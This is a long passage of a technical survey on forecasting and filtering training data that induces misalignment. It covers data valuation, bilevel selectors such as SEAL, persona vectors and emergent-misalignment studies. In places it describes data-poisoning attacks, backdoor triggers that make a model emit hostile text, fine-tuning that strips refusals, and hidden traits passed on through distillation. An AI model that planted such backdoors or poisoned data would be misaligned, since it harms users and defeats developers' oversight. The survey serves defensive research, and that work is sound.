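Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any list of values and any two training sets, one performance measure that produces those values favors the first set, and another that produces the same values favors the second. In the worst case, a rule that uses only the values can't choose between the sets better than chance. The same limit applies to leave-one-out effects and to the Banzhaf value. A datamodel's coefficients amount to Banzhaf values if each subset includes each example with probability one half and the regression has no penalty.

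Real measures are less arbitrary than this worst case. Selecting by Shapley value gives the best possible set if the pool splits into good and bad examples, swapping a bad one for a good one never makes the result worse, and the developer keeps as many examples as there are good ones. It also does so for any number of examples kept if each example has a fixed weight and the result never falls as the total weight rises. The pool of D1, D2 and E can't be given such weights. E adds less than D2 when each is used alone, so it would need a lower weight, but E adds more than D2 when D1 is already present.

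Experiments with logistic regression matched the theory. On clean data, Shapley selection was about as good as an average random subset and much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best random subset. Wang, Yang and colleagues also found a partial test for when to trust the values. They fit a function of total weight to the results already collected to estimate the values. Selection tends to work when the function fits well, but the outcome is hard to predict when it fits badly.

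In-Run Data Shapley's success on the Pile is consistent with this, since many of the texts it marked as harmful were visibly low quality. A pool that mixes bad advice with harmless conversations may suit the method just as well, but data whose harm depends on the data around it, like the examples that Clarke and colleagues studied, would not.

One remedy for redundancy is to recompute the scores after each choice, as GREATS does within a batch. In the second case above, once source 1 is in the training set, source 2 adds nothing and source 3 adds 1/3. Recomputing doesn't help with two examples that work only in combination, because neither has any effect until the other is present.

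The proof also assumes exact Shapley values, which nobody can compute for a large network. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that estimates from several older methods, including Shapley values, have often poorly matched the results of retraining.

### A second target needs its own values

Like one-step forecasts, all these values describe only an example's effect on the chosen target measure. E's misbehaviour value is 0.1 no matter how much the model also learns from it about programming.

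Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from each of 22 British health centres for predicting each of three cancers. Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the general population, but patients and healthy people in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age, which explains the negative value. We can't infer from this how useful the same records are for predicting breast cancer.

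The values of training examples can carry over between related tasks. When Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry selected data for three language tasks together, the resulting models did as well on a range of other benchmarks as models trained on randomly chosen data with twice the computation. But they had chosen the three tasks to represent common language problems, and they had to test the models on the other benchmarks to learn that the benefit carried over.

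Two measures still need separate values when they are combined into one score. If the target is skill minus misbehaviour, an example's Shapley value is its value for skill minus its value for misbehaviour. A result of 0 could mean that the example affects neither, or that it increases both by the same large amount.

Data Shapley and datamodels need no extra training for a second target, because a developer can test the same models for both misbehaviour and skill. Simfluence needs a second simulator, which can use the same runs if the developer recorded both measures during training. In-Run Data Shapley needs both sets of test questions before training begins.

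## Training a selector for the data

A developer can train a selector instead of scoring examples and picking a cut-off. The developer supplies a trusted set of examples that show how the model should behave. An optimiser then adjusts the weights on the candidate data until a model trained with those weights does well on the trusted set. Researchers call this bilevel optimisation because it nests one training problem inside another.

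### The two problems and the penalty

Give each candidate a number ωᵢ, and turn these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(ωᵢ) / (sum of exp(ωⱼ) over the whole pool)

The two problems are then

inner: θ*(w) = the parameters that minimise the sum of wᵢ × (loss on example i)

outer: choose w to minimise T(θ*(w))

The target measure here is T, the average loss on the trusted set. The weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the selector could set them all to 0 and leave the model with no data to train on.

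Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a new model to the end after every change in the weights. A metagradient avoids this but requires second derivatives. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, used a penalty method that needs only ordinary gradients. (SEAL is short for safety-enhanced aligned fine-tuning and is unrelated to the self-adapting language models of the same name.) The penalty is

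p(w, θ) = (weighted loss at θ) − (lowest weighted loss that any parameters reach)

It is 0 if θ solves the inner problem and positive otherwise. The algorithm adjusts w and θ together to minimise

(1 − γ) T(θ) + γ p(w, θ)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Raising γ during the run pushes θ closer to a true solution of the inner problem.

In practice, the algorithm starts with two copies of a model that already behaves safely:

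1. The guided copy trains on both the trusted set and the weighted candidates. The unguided copy trains only on the weighted candidates.
2. For each candidate it draws, the algorithm subtracts the unguided copy's loss from the guided copy's loss.
3. If the result is positive, learning from the trusted set has made that candidate harder to fit, so the algorithm lowers its weight. If the result is negative, it raises the weight.

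If a harmful answer has a loss of 2.0 in the guided copy and 0.5 in the unguided one, the difference is 1.5, so the answer's weight falls. A difficult but harmless maths answer might have a loss of 2.0 in both copies, so its weight would stay the same.

Shen and colleagues left out the unguided copy in their experiments to save memory. They assumed a large model can fit every candidate almost perfectly, which would make the subtracted loss close to 0. The weight then falls in proportion to the guided copy's loss alone, so the harmful answer and the maths answer lose weight equally fast. An example the model hasn't learned yet also has a high loss, so this shortcut could drop some of the most useful examples.

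### How well SEAL worked

For their main test, Shen and colleagues built a pool of 90,000 ordinary instructions with answers, taken from the SlimOrca dataset, and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges in which people had tried to provoke an assistant into harmful answers. The trusted set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. They kept the top 80% of the pool, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on it, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole pool. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the new model, so 50 is a tie.

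| Training data | Helpful and harmless dialogues | Ordinary instructions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 |
| 80% chosen by DSIR | 57.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Whole pool plus safety examples | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 |
| 80% chosen by SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| 80% chosen by SEAL plus safety examples | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 |

DSIR is a content filter that picks examples whose words and short phrases resemble those in the trusted set. It did best on ordinary instructions, but SEAL did much better on harmful requests. Adding a few safety examples, equal to 2–3% of the dataset, was a strong alternative to filtering. On another model, Merlinite-7B, adding safety examples did slightly better than SEAL on harmful requests.

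This was a fairly easy test for a selector because the trusted set came from the same source as the harmless examples, and the share of data dropped (20%) was almost exactly the share of unsafe exchanges in the pool.

Training on less data also improved safety by itself. Fine-tuning Merlinite-7B on a random 20% of the pool gave a safety score 15.2 points higher than fine-tuning on the whole pool, while 20% chosen by SEAL gave a gain of 14.5. SEAL clearly beat random selection only when more data was kept. With 80% of the pool, it raised the score by 15.7 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection. The selector was trained using the much smaller Pythia-2.8B, so its weights carried over to a different model. Training it took 14 hours, nearly as long as the 16 hours of fine-tuning on the whole pool.

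When the pool contained only harmless instructions, SEAL helped little. Its average gain across the three tests was 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for random selection.

### What came after SEAL

Newer methods have largely superseded SEAL. In *Two to Tango*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran SEAL on the same kind of pool with Llama-3-8B, and it averaged 64.0 on two safety tests. Two other 2026 methods, TOSS and SQSD, scored about 82, and the group's own method, DualSelect, scored 88.0.

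SEAL scores every candidate against the whole trusted set. But different fine-tuning data conflicts with different parts of that set, so DualSelect updates which parts it uses once per pass through the data. It picks the tenth of the safe answers that the model fits worst and whose gradients most oppose the current direction of training. Within each batch, it then favours examples that the model already fits well and whose gradients agree with those safe answers. Besides selecting data, it adds a fraction of the safe answers' gradient to every training step.

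Chen and colleagues held the training examples fixed to isolate the effect of choosing the safe answers. A random tenth of the safe answers gave a safety average of 80.8. Choosing them once by how much they conflicted with the training data gave 84.5, and DualSelect's repeated selection gave 88.0. The model refused only 5.8% of harmless requests, compared with 4.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, asked when a selector is better than adding the trusted examples to the training data. They call a candidate useful if some model that is optimal on the trusted set also fits that candidate perfectly. They assume that a model can fit the whole candidate pool perfectly, but that no such model is also optimal on the trusted set. Under these assumptions, they prove that an ideal selector puts all its weight on useful candidates,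 while mixing always leaves some weight on the others. Mixing also ends with a higher loss on the trusted set than the selector does once the pool's share of the mixture passes a threshold.

The proof does not establish how many useful examples the selector keeps. A selector that put all its weight on one useful example would also satisfy the proven result, though the resulting model would have learned almost nothing from the pool.

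A selector like SEAL drops a question along with its answer, even if only the answer is bad. Xiao and colleagues' method keeps some of these questions and has the current model write new answers. It gives more weight to the new answers that become more likely as the model learns from the trusted set. With Llama-3-8B on SEAL's pool, rewriting answers to the lowest-ranked 10% of questions lowered the loss on the trusted type of data from 0.85 to 0.82, compared with 0.88 for mixing. In a similar experiment, writing one answer per question lengthened a run from 11.75 to 13.78 hours. Rewriting 20% of the answers made training unstable, perhaps because the new answers were too noisy.

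The same optimisation can also choose data to repair a model that has learned something harmful. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used it to pick a single example from 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. The outer objective was to keep the repaired model close to the original model on harmful requests and to the fine-tuned model on its new task. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 95.5% of harmful requests. Ten passes over the chosen example, a brief refusal to explain how to bypass security checks, reduced this to 0%. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4%, below its original 23.6%. These tests measured refusals, so they don't show whether one example could also repair the broad misbehaviour seen in emergent misalignment.

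### A network that scores new text

SEAL learns one number per example, so it can't score a candidate that wasn't in its pool. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a network that reads a piece of text and outputs its value. The network, a transformer with 50 million parameters, learns as follows:

1. It scores each text in a batch, and a softmax turns the scores into weights.
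2. A language model with 400 million parameters takes two training steps on weighted batches.
3. The program measures the language model's loss on held-out text and computes the metagradient of that loss with respect to the scoring network's parameters.
4. It averages the resulting updates over eight language models and changes the scoring network accordingly. From time to time it restarts the language models, so that the network learns to score data for every stage of training.

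Two steps is a very short horizon. Extending it to as many as eight steps made little difference, but the final models trained for up to 48,000 steps.

To filter data, the developer draws a larger batch than needed and keeps the texts with the highest scores. The best share to discard was 75% for the Pile, 50% for the lightly filtered web collection C4/noclean, and 10% for the cleaner C4. Calian and colleagues found these shares with models of 50 million parameters, and the same shares were best at every size up to a billion.

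The selected data reduced the computation needed to match ordinary training by up to 46.6%, after counting the computation used to score the text. Training the scoring network took another 58.4% of the computation needed to train a billion-parameter model, so at the highest saving, the method would reduce total computation once two such models were trained. The gains were largest on the messier datasets. On the Pile, a billion-parameter model's accuracy at choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage rose from 41.5% to 46.2%. On C4 it rose only from 50.3% to 50.8%, and the loss on Wikipedia became slightly worse.

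Calian and colleagues trained their scoring network using language models of a single size, but its scores also worked well for other sizes. Across three datasets, four model sizes from 50 million to a billion parameters, and seven tests, 73 of 84 results improved. A single scoring network could therefore serve many training runs. They trained theirs only to make learning faster, so using one to address misbehaviour would still require a suitable held-out set.

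### Editing the dataset by metagradient

Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to choose data without a scoring network. Their method, metagradient descent, keeps a count of how many copies of each example the training set contains:

1. Start with a random selection, train on it, and compute the metagradient of the loss on some target questions.
2. Pick a random share of the pool. Add one copy of each picked example that should lower the loss, and remove one copy of each that should raise it.
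3. Train on the new dataset and repeat.

Because the method recomputes every forecast after changing the data, it can stop adding examples once they have become redundant.

Metagradient descent was tested on the small version of DataComp, a competition to choose training data for a model that matches images with captions. The organisers fix the training recipe and score each entry on 38 tests. The method beat the previous best by about as much as that one had beaten training on unfiltered data. Its target questions came from spare examples for some of the same tests, so it was optimising for something close to the final score.

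Engstrom and colleagues also selected instructions for fine-tuning Gemma-2B from the collections that Xia and colleagues had used for LESS.

| Training data | Reasoning (BBH) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The improvement was modest, and the method showed signs of overfitting. It adjusted 270,679 counts to lower the loss on only a handful of target questions, so it could easily find data that suited those questions and little else.

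The same gradient can be used to make a dataset worse. In the CIFAR-10 attack mentioned earlier, which cut accuracy from 92% to 78%, Engstrom and colleagues altered existing images instead of selecting harmful ones. They changed the images a little at a time, in the direction that would raise the loss on a separate set of images, and retrained after each change. For comparison, a one-layer network reaches 83% on the clean images. The best earlier attack under the same limits on the altered images lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

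The generator in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* writes an entire dataset from scratch. Developers who buy data or collect it from the web therefore can't assume that all harmful examples in it are accidental.

### Choosing data for an internal structure

All these selectors choose data to reduce the loss on some set of examples. But two models can give the same answers on those examples and still behave differently elsewhere, because they compute the answers in different ways. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) instead chooses data to produce a particular structure inside the model.

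They begin by measuring how strongly each part of a trained model responds to extra weight on each kind of training data. The measurements are covariances, estimated by the same kind of sampling as Kreer and colleagues' version of influence. For an attention head, for example, they measure how freely its parameters can vary without raising the loss. All the responses go into a matrix χ, with a row for each internal measure and a column for each kind of data. For small changes,

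change in structure = χ × (change in data weights)

Patterning inverts this relation:

change in data weights = χ⁺ × (desired change in structure)

χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the weights that produces the desired effect. Suppose a structural measure rises by 3 per unit of weight on one kind of text and by 4 per unit on another. To raise it by 1, the formula adds 0.12 to the weight on the first kind and 0.16 to the weight on the second, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. Some structures don't respond to any combination of the available data, and no reweighting can produce those.

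Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit, a set of attention heads that help a model repeat sequences from earlier in the text. If "the cat" has already appeared, these heads make "cat" more likely after the next "the". They used the measurements to identify the tokens linked to this circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving those tokens a weight of 0 almost completely prevented the circuit from forming. Doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form earlier, and quadrupling it often produced three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

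Their other experiment is closer to the problem of misaligned lessons. They trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were correctly nested. In the training data, every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a model could get every answer right just by counting. Testing which rule a model has learned requires sequences such as "))((", which the training data lacked. A content filter would have nothing to remove, because every label was correct under both rules.

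According to the theory behind patterning, when two solutions fit the data equally well, training tends to favour the simpler one, meaning the one where more changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unchanged. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for sequences that would make one rule, nesting or counting, more complex than the other, and added more like them to the training data. They trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model that has learned nesting rejects these sequences, while one that only counts brackets accepts them.

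| Training data | Average accuracy on the test sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With added sequences meant to make nesting more complex | 0.4% |
| With added sequences meant to make counting more complex | 49.7% |

With the first addition, all 100 models learned to count. The other addition shifted models towards nesting. It was meant to do this by making counting more complex, but it made both rules simpler, nesting more so than counting. The formula assumes tiny changes to the data, and these additions were probably too large for it.

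The choice of training data can influence which of two rules a model learns, even when every example is correct. But Wang and Murfet already knew both rules and had trained models that followed each one. A developer trying to prevent deception would need a comparable way to recognise and measure the unwanted structure, which is much harder to do in a large model.

### What the trusted set leaves out

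A selector judges data only by its effect on what the trusted set measures, so it can choose data that harms the model in other ways. In the one-step example with two parameters, if the trusted set tested only skill, the selector would not rank B above C, even though C also raises misbehaviour.

The proof by Xiao and colleagues has the same gap. Suppose the trusted set consists of refusals to harmful requests, and a candidate teaches the model to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears. A model can refuse everything in the trusted set and still learn to misbehave on the phrase, so the candidate counts as useful.

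DataRater's held-out text came from the same collection as the training text. This suits a developer who wants a model to learn that collection faster, but it would be a poor choice for removing misaligned data. If the collection is full of bad advice, the held-out text is too, and the selector will favour texts that help a model predict bad advice.

The trusted set can also cause a selector to drop good data. On the Pile, which is more than 97% English, DataRater gave low scores to garbled text and scanning errors, but also to text in other languages. Calian and colleagues warn that it could also give low scores to text about groups of people who are missing from the held-out data.

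Refreshing the trusted examples during training, as DualSelect does, helps the selector find the relevant ones in a large pool, but it can't add kinds of examples that the pool lacks. For instance, a trusted set without prompts that mention an educational purpose might never have exposed the misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found.

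## Forecasting from the model's internal activations

As a language model reads or writes text, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations encode what the model has computed about the text so far, such as its topic and tone. Some methods forecast the effect of training data directly from activations. Most need only the model as it is before training, with no gradients, trusted set or trial run.

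### Persona vectors and projection difference

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods in 2025. It scores training data with persona vectors, one for each character trait. According to Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), the developer supplies only the name of a trait and a description, and an automated process does the rest:

1. It writes instructions that bring out the trait and instructions that bring out its opposite, such as telling the model to be evil or to be kind.
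2. It has the model answer questions under both kinds of instructions and records the activations.
3. It averages the activations over each set of answers and subtracts one average from the other. The result is the persona vector.

The team tested whether a vector controls its trait by steering, which means adding the vector to the activations while the model writes. Steering with the "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and the "sycophancy" vector made it flatter the user.

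Now let v be a persona vector of length 1, and let a(answer) be the model's average activation over the tokens of an answer. The dot product v · a(answer) measures how far the answer lies along the trait direction. The score of a training example is its projection difference:

projection difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Suppose activations have only two entries and v = (0.6, 0.8). On some prompt, the model's own answer has activation (2, 1), which lies 2 units along v, and the training answer has activation (5, 5), which lies 7 units along it. The projection difference is 5, so training on this example should make the model more evil. Another prompt asks for a villain's speech. The training answer again lies at 7, but the model's own answer already lies at 6.5. The projection difference is only 0.5, so training on this example should make the model only slightly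 more evil.

The team tested the score on datasets built to induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wrong answers to school maths problems, which looked only mildly bad, induced all three traits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes that the team found a strong correlation between how far training had moved a model along a persona vector and how much of the trait the model showed. Developers can measure that movement only after training, but they can calculate the projection difference beforehand, and Anthropic reports that it also predicted well which datasets would induce which traits.

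Datasets built to induce a trait probably differ from each other more than ordinary datasets do, which makes them easier to rank. The team ran a harder test on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They trained models on either the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring examples, or random ones. Compared with random examples, high-scoring ones increased the trait and low-scoring ones usually reduced it. This remained true after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining high-scoring examples would be hard to spot by reading. Requests for romantic roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

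### From influence functions to a dot product

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show that the projection difference approximates an influence function. They wanted influence scores that follow a trait instead of the wording of one test answer. In one example, a misaligned model answered a question about revenge and mentioned identity checks and speech laws in passing. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and dining. When Kowal and colleagues traced the "evil" direction instead, they found data about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

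The derivation starts from the usual formula, influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹g. The first change is to the target measure φ, which becomes v · a(test answer), the activation along the trait direction on a test answer. By the chain rule, both gradients then split into two parts:

∇φ = Kᵀv and g = Jᵀδ

Here δ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. J is the Jacobian for the training example, a table of how much each activation changes per unit change in each parameter, and K is the same table for the test answer. Substituting these gives Concept Influence:

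influence = −(Kᵀv) · H⁻¹(Jᵀδ)

This version ignores the exact words of the test answer, which is the aim, but it also ignores any misbehaviour that doesn't activate v.

The next step sets the curvature matrix H to the identity matrix, which leaves

influence ≈ −v · (KJᵀ)δ

This discards the difference between steep and flat directions of the training loss, so example B from the earlier sections would look harmless again.

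The product KJᵀ describes how a change learned on the training example carries over to the test answer. Setting it to the identity as well removes the Jacobians:

influence ≈ −v · δ

The formula no longer includes the test answer. A training example's push along v counts in full whether or not the example resembles the test question, so the score no longer reflects how what the model learns from the example generalises. This may be why the shortcuts did worst on wrong maths answers, the data least like the test questions, when Kowal and colleagues removed high-scoring examples and retrained.

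To reach the projection difference, they replace −δ with a(training answer) − a(model's own answer). (They omit the minus signs in the later steps, but the signs are needed to get the direction right.) This replacement is plausible but not strictly derived, because −δ is the change in activations that would most quickly make the training answer more likely, and that change need not point towards the activations the model has when it reads the answer. The replacement also discards the size of the loss gradient, so the score is no longer in units of any forecast change.

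The last shortcut drops the model's own answer, leaving the dot product v · a(training answer), which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter. The score no longer accounts for what the model already does, so the villain's speech from the example would score 7 instead of 0.5, the same as the answer that would teach the model something.

The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

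| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The first two figures exclude the time needed to estimate the inverse curvature. Generating the model's own answers takes up most of the time for the projection difference. At these speeds, a million examples would take about 13 days with influence functions, 39 hours with the projection difference and 16 hours with the vector filter. The shortcuts also work before the model has trained on the data, whereas Kowal and colleagues computed the gradient scores with answers from a model that already had.

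The three methods that use v mostly agreed with each other more than the two shortcuts agreed with ordinary influence functions. The choice of target therefore seems to affect the ranking strongly, even when the method ignores gradients.

A text can also have a high dot product only because it is about the trait. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found features in the activations that could turn misalignment on and off. A search of a million web documents for text that matched these features turned up stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same material did. A vector filter applied to general web text might therefore remove a lot of harmless fiction.

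### Injecting the average activation of a dataset

Persona vectors require a separate vector for every trait. Data2Behavior, the task that Wang and colleagues set in February 2026, is to forecast unintended behaviour from the data alone. Their method for it works as follows:

1. Run the untrained model on the training examples and record the activations at the last token of each, in every layer.
2. Average them over the examples, layer by layer.
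3. Ask the model test questions, such as who its favourite leader is, while adding α times the average to its activations in every layer.
4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour in question.

They tried this on subliminal-learning data, including the Reagan dataset described earlier. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the thing in question.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
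|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts were close, and the third at least had the right direction. The forecast for New York failed partly because most of the collapse came from fine-tuning itself. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%. The method also had no good way to forecast a fall. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and kept the one that brought out the behaviour most strongly while the model still wrote coherently. The model is unchanged at α = 0, so a forecast chosen this way should never be below the starting rate.

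The forecast depends heavily on the choice of α. With an average from only four of the Reagan examples, it was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and 0% at α = 3, where the model started to produce repetitive nonsense. A developer who doesn't know the right answer has no obvious way to get a reliable rate from such results.

Forecasts of unsafe answers were less informative. Before training, the model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of adversarial prompts. The method forecast 52.1% after training on harmless instructions that didn't mention safety, and about 45% after training on either secure or insecure code. The actual rates were 44.85% for the instructions, 47.85% for secure code and 45.4% for insecure code. The method correctly forecast a rise each time, but it forecast the highest rate for the instructions, when secure code actually had the highest.

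A forecast took about 450 seconds on the panda data, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. But it covers a whole dataset and doesn't identify which examples to drop. Every example in these tests came from a biased source, and the signal would presumably weaken if most of the pool were clean. *Alignment Forecasting* also points out that outsiders can't use the method on closed models, because it needs the activations.

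Other evidence casts doubt on whether activations contain the subliminal signal at all. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) used prompts or steering vectors to give teacher models a preference for particular animals, then had them write lists of numbers. They ran Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on these lists without training either model on them. For the steered teachers, the average activations differed from those on ordinary numbers, but the difference was unrelated to the animal, and adding it to the model's activations did not change the model's preferences. The average gradients did point partly towards the right animal, clearly in Gemma and more faintly in Llama. For the prompted teachers, they found nothing in either the activations or the gradients.

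Wang and colleagues used a prompted teacher for their panda data, so their result conflicts with Hadley and Gultepe's. They worked with larger models and added the average in every layer, which may have let them detect a signal that Hadley and Gultepe missed. Their method also forecast no notable change for ordinary number lists, so it did not find pandas in every dataset. But they chose α based on the results it gave, which made a success easier to get.

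Hadley and Gultepe also suggest why activations might fail. When they added random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student, the hidden preference transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. This suggests that the link between an animal and a list of numbers is partly an accident of the parameters and not a meaning that activations would represent.

### Which prompts a dataset will affect

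Bad training data doesn't affect all of a model's answers equally. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, forecast which prompts it will affect most. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Their 822 test prompts came from real chatbot conversations and were ones that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They proceeded as follows:

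1. They ran the untrained model on the training prompts and averaged the activations at the last token to find the centre of the training data.
2. For each test prompt, they computed its distance from that centre, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. They fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers to the test prompts from 0 to 100 for evil.
4. They sorted the prompts by distance, put them into groups of up to 20, and compared each group's distance with its average score.

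The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. For the untrained models it was only −0.07, which means the nearby prompts were not simply prompts that elicit evil answers from any model.

These correlations are probably higher than a developer would get in practice, because averaging within groups removes much of the noise in individual answers and Li and colleagues report the best layer for each combination. Many other layers also worked, though. The correlations also depend on the measure of distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, the correlation changed sign for Gemma trained on insecure code, because the result mostly reflected the overall size of the activations.

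The correlation may be confounded in the three advice datasets, where the nearest test prompts tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The nearest prompts for insecure code did not tend to be open-ended, and the correlation held there too.

The distance can't separate good data from bad because it depends only on the training prompts. The same medical questions paired with correct answers would have the same centre. A developer would need some other sign that the data is harmful, and could then use the distance to decide which prompts to test first.

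The distance also barely predicted how evil scores changed when Li and colleagues paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to its end, even though the scores changed a great deal. A direction fitted to the scores from the main test did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. But fitting it requires answers from the misaligned model, so it can't be used to forecast the scores before training.

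A developer can use the results of a trial run, without activations, to forecast how far misbehaviour will spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. When the rates for any two subjects were plotted against each other after a standard transformation, they fell close to a single line across models and training settings. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate for unsafe advice (a median R² of 0.67, where 1 is perfect) than for sycophancy (0.94).

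### One direction or several

A single persona vector can serve as a general filter only if different kinds of bad data move the model in roughly the same direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that this is the case. They extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets, and most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

Li and colleagues found that this holds mainly when the datasets share a format. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code with the same content lowered its direction's similarity to the original to 0.46. Across their datasets, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

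The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. If there were one universal misalignment direction, both removals should have lowered the rate.

Li and colleagues also question whether these models have taken on an evil persona. On a broader set of prompts, four models trained on insecure code had an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and evil. When they instead told the untrained models to be evil, the average was −0.08, with individual results from −0.66 to 0.69. Persona vectors come from models following such instructions, and a model trained on bad data may misbehave differently.

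Differences in how the models were trained may explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues tuned every parameter in their 12 main runs. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code moved towards the persona direction when tuned with low-rank adapters, but not when all its parameters were tuned on the same data. In the same paper, removing the persona component from the activations reduced misalignment, which supports the persona account. Kowal and colleagues also used adapters, so their results may overstate how reliable persona vectors are for full fine-tuning.

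### Traits nobody has named

A developer has to name a trait to use a persona vector. Injecting average activations reveals only behaviour that the test questions cover. Hadley and Gultepe did find a signal in the gradients, but they recognised it only because they already had a vector for each animal.

Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid this with a small story-writing model trained to print hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They looked for features that were present after this training but not before, without using any knowledge of the trigger. Most of the training examples that scored high on these features contained the trigger.

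In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for unknown traits in changes to the parameters instead. They fine-tune copies of a model on several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task. The skills vary from task to task, but a hidden trait should move the parameters in nearly the same way every time. They find the most consistent direction by dividing the average change by its variance. When the hidden trait was a preference for an animal, exaggerating the change in that direction made models mention the animal in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method can clean up a model or expose a bad teacher, but it can't screen data before any training because it requires a fine-tuning run for every dataset.

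## Forecasting by having a language model read the data

Having a language model read a dataset to forecast its effect requires only the text, while forecasting from activations requires access to a model's internals. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues tested how well a language model can predict the results of training this way. They gave it a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy, and asked for the probability that training the model on the dataset would make that failure clearly more common.

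### The benchmark

The benchmark has over 5,000 of these questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten datasets each teach one failure in one subject, such as flattery in business advice. GPT-4o wrote their answers, and Chen and colleagues kept only those that showed the failure and that a GPT-5 monitor did not flag as unsafe. Six datasets contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two public collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and are either clean or have flawed examples in 10%, 25% or 50% of their rows.

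To measure a failure, they ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and sample 20 answers to each. In one sycophancy question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the user's instinct. A failure counts as having emerged if its rate passes two tests:

1. The rise across the 200 questions is statistically significant.
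2. The average rise is larger than harmless training usually causes in the same model. Chen and colleagues fine-tune each model on the six factual datasets and set the threshold at the mean change plus K standard deviations. They choose K for each model so that harmless data passes at most 5% of the time.

If harmless training raises sycophancy by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and K is 2, a rise must exceed 2 points to count. Without the second test, a rise of half a point could be enough.

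Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models for the test set, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Developers face the same situation when they have results from older models and want to predict how a stronger one will respond. Weak models may be a poor guide, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment is more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67 with size). Chen and colleagues also held out nine datasets, so each of the 426 test questions pairs a held-out model with a held-out dataset. The failure emerged in 22% of them.

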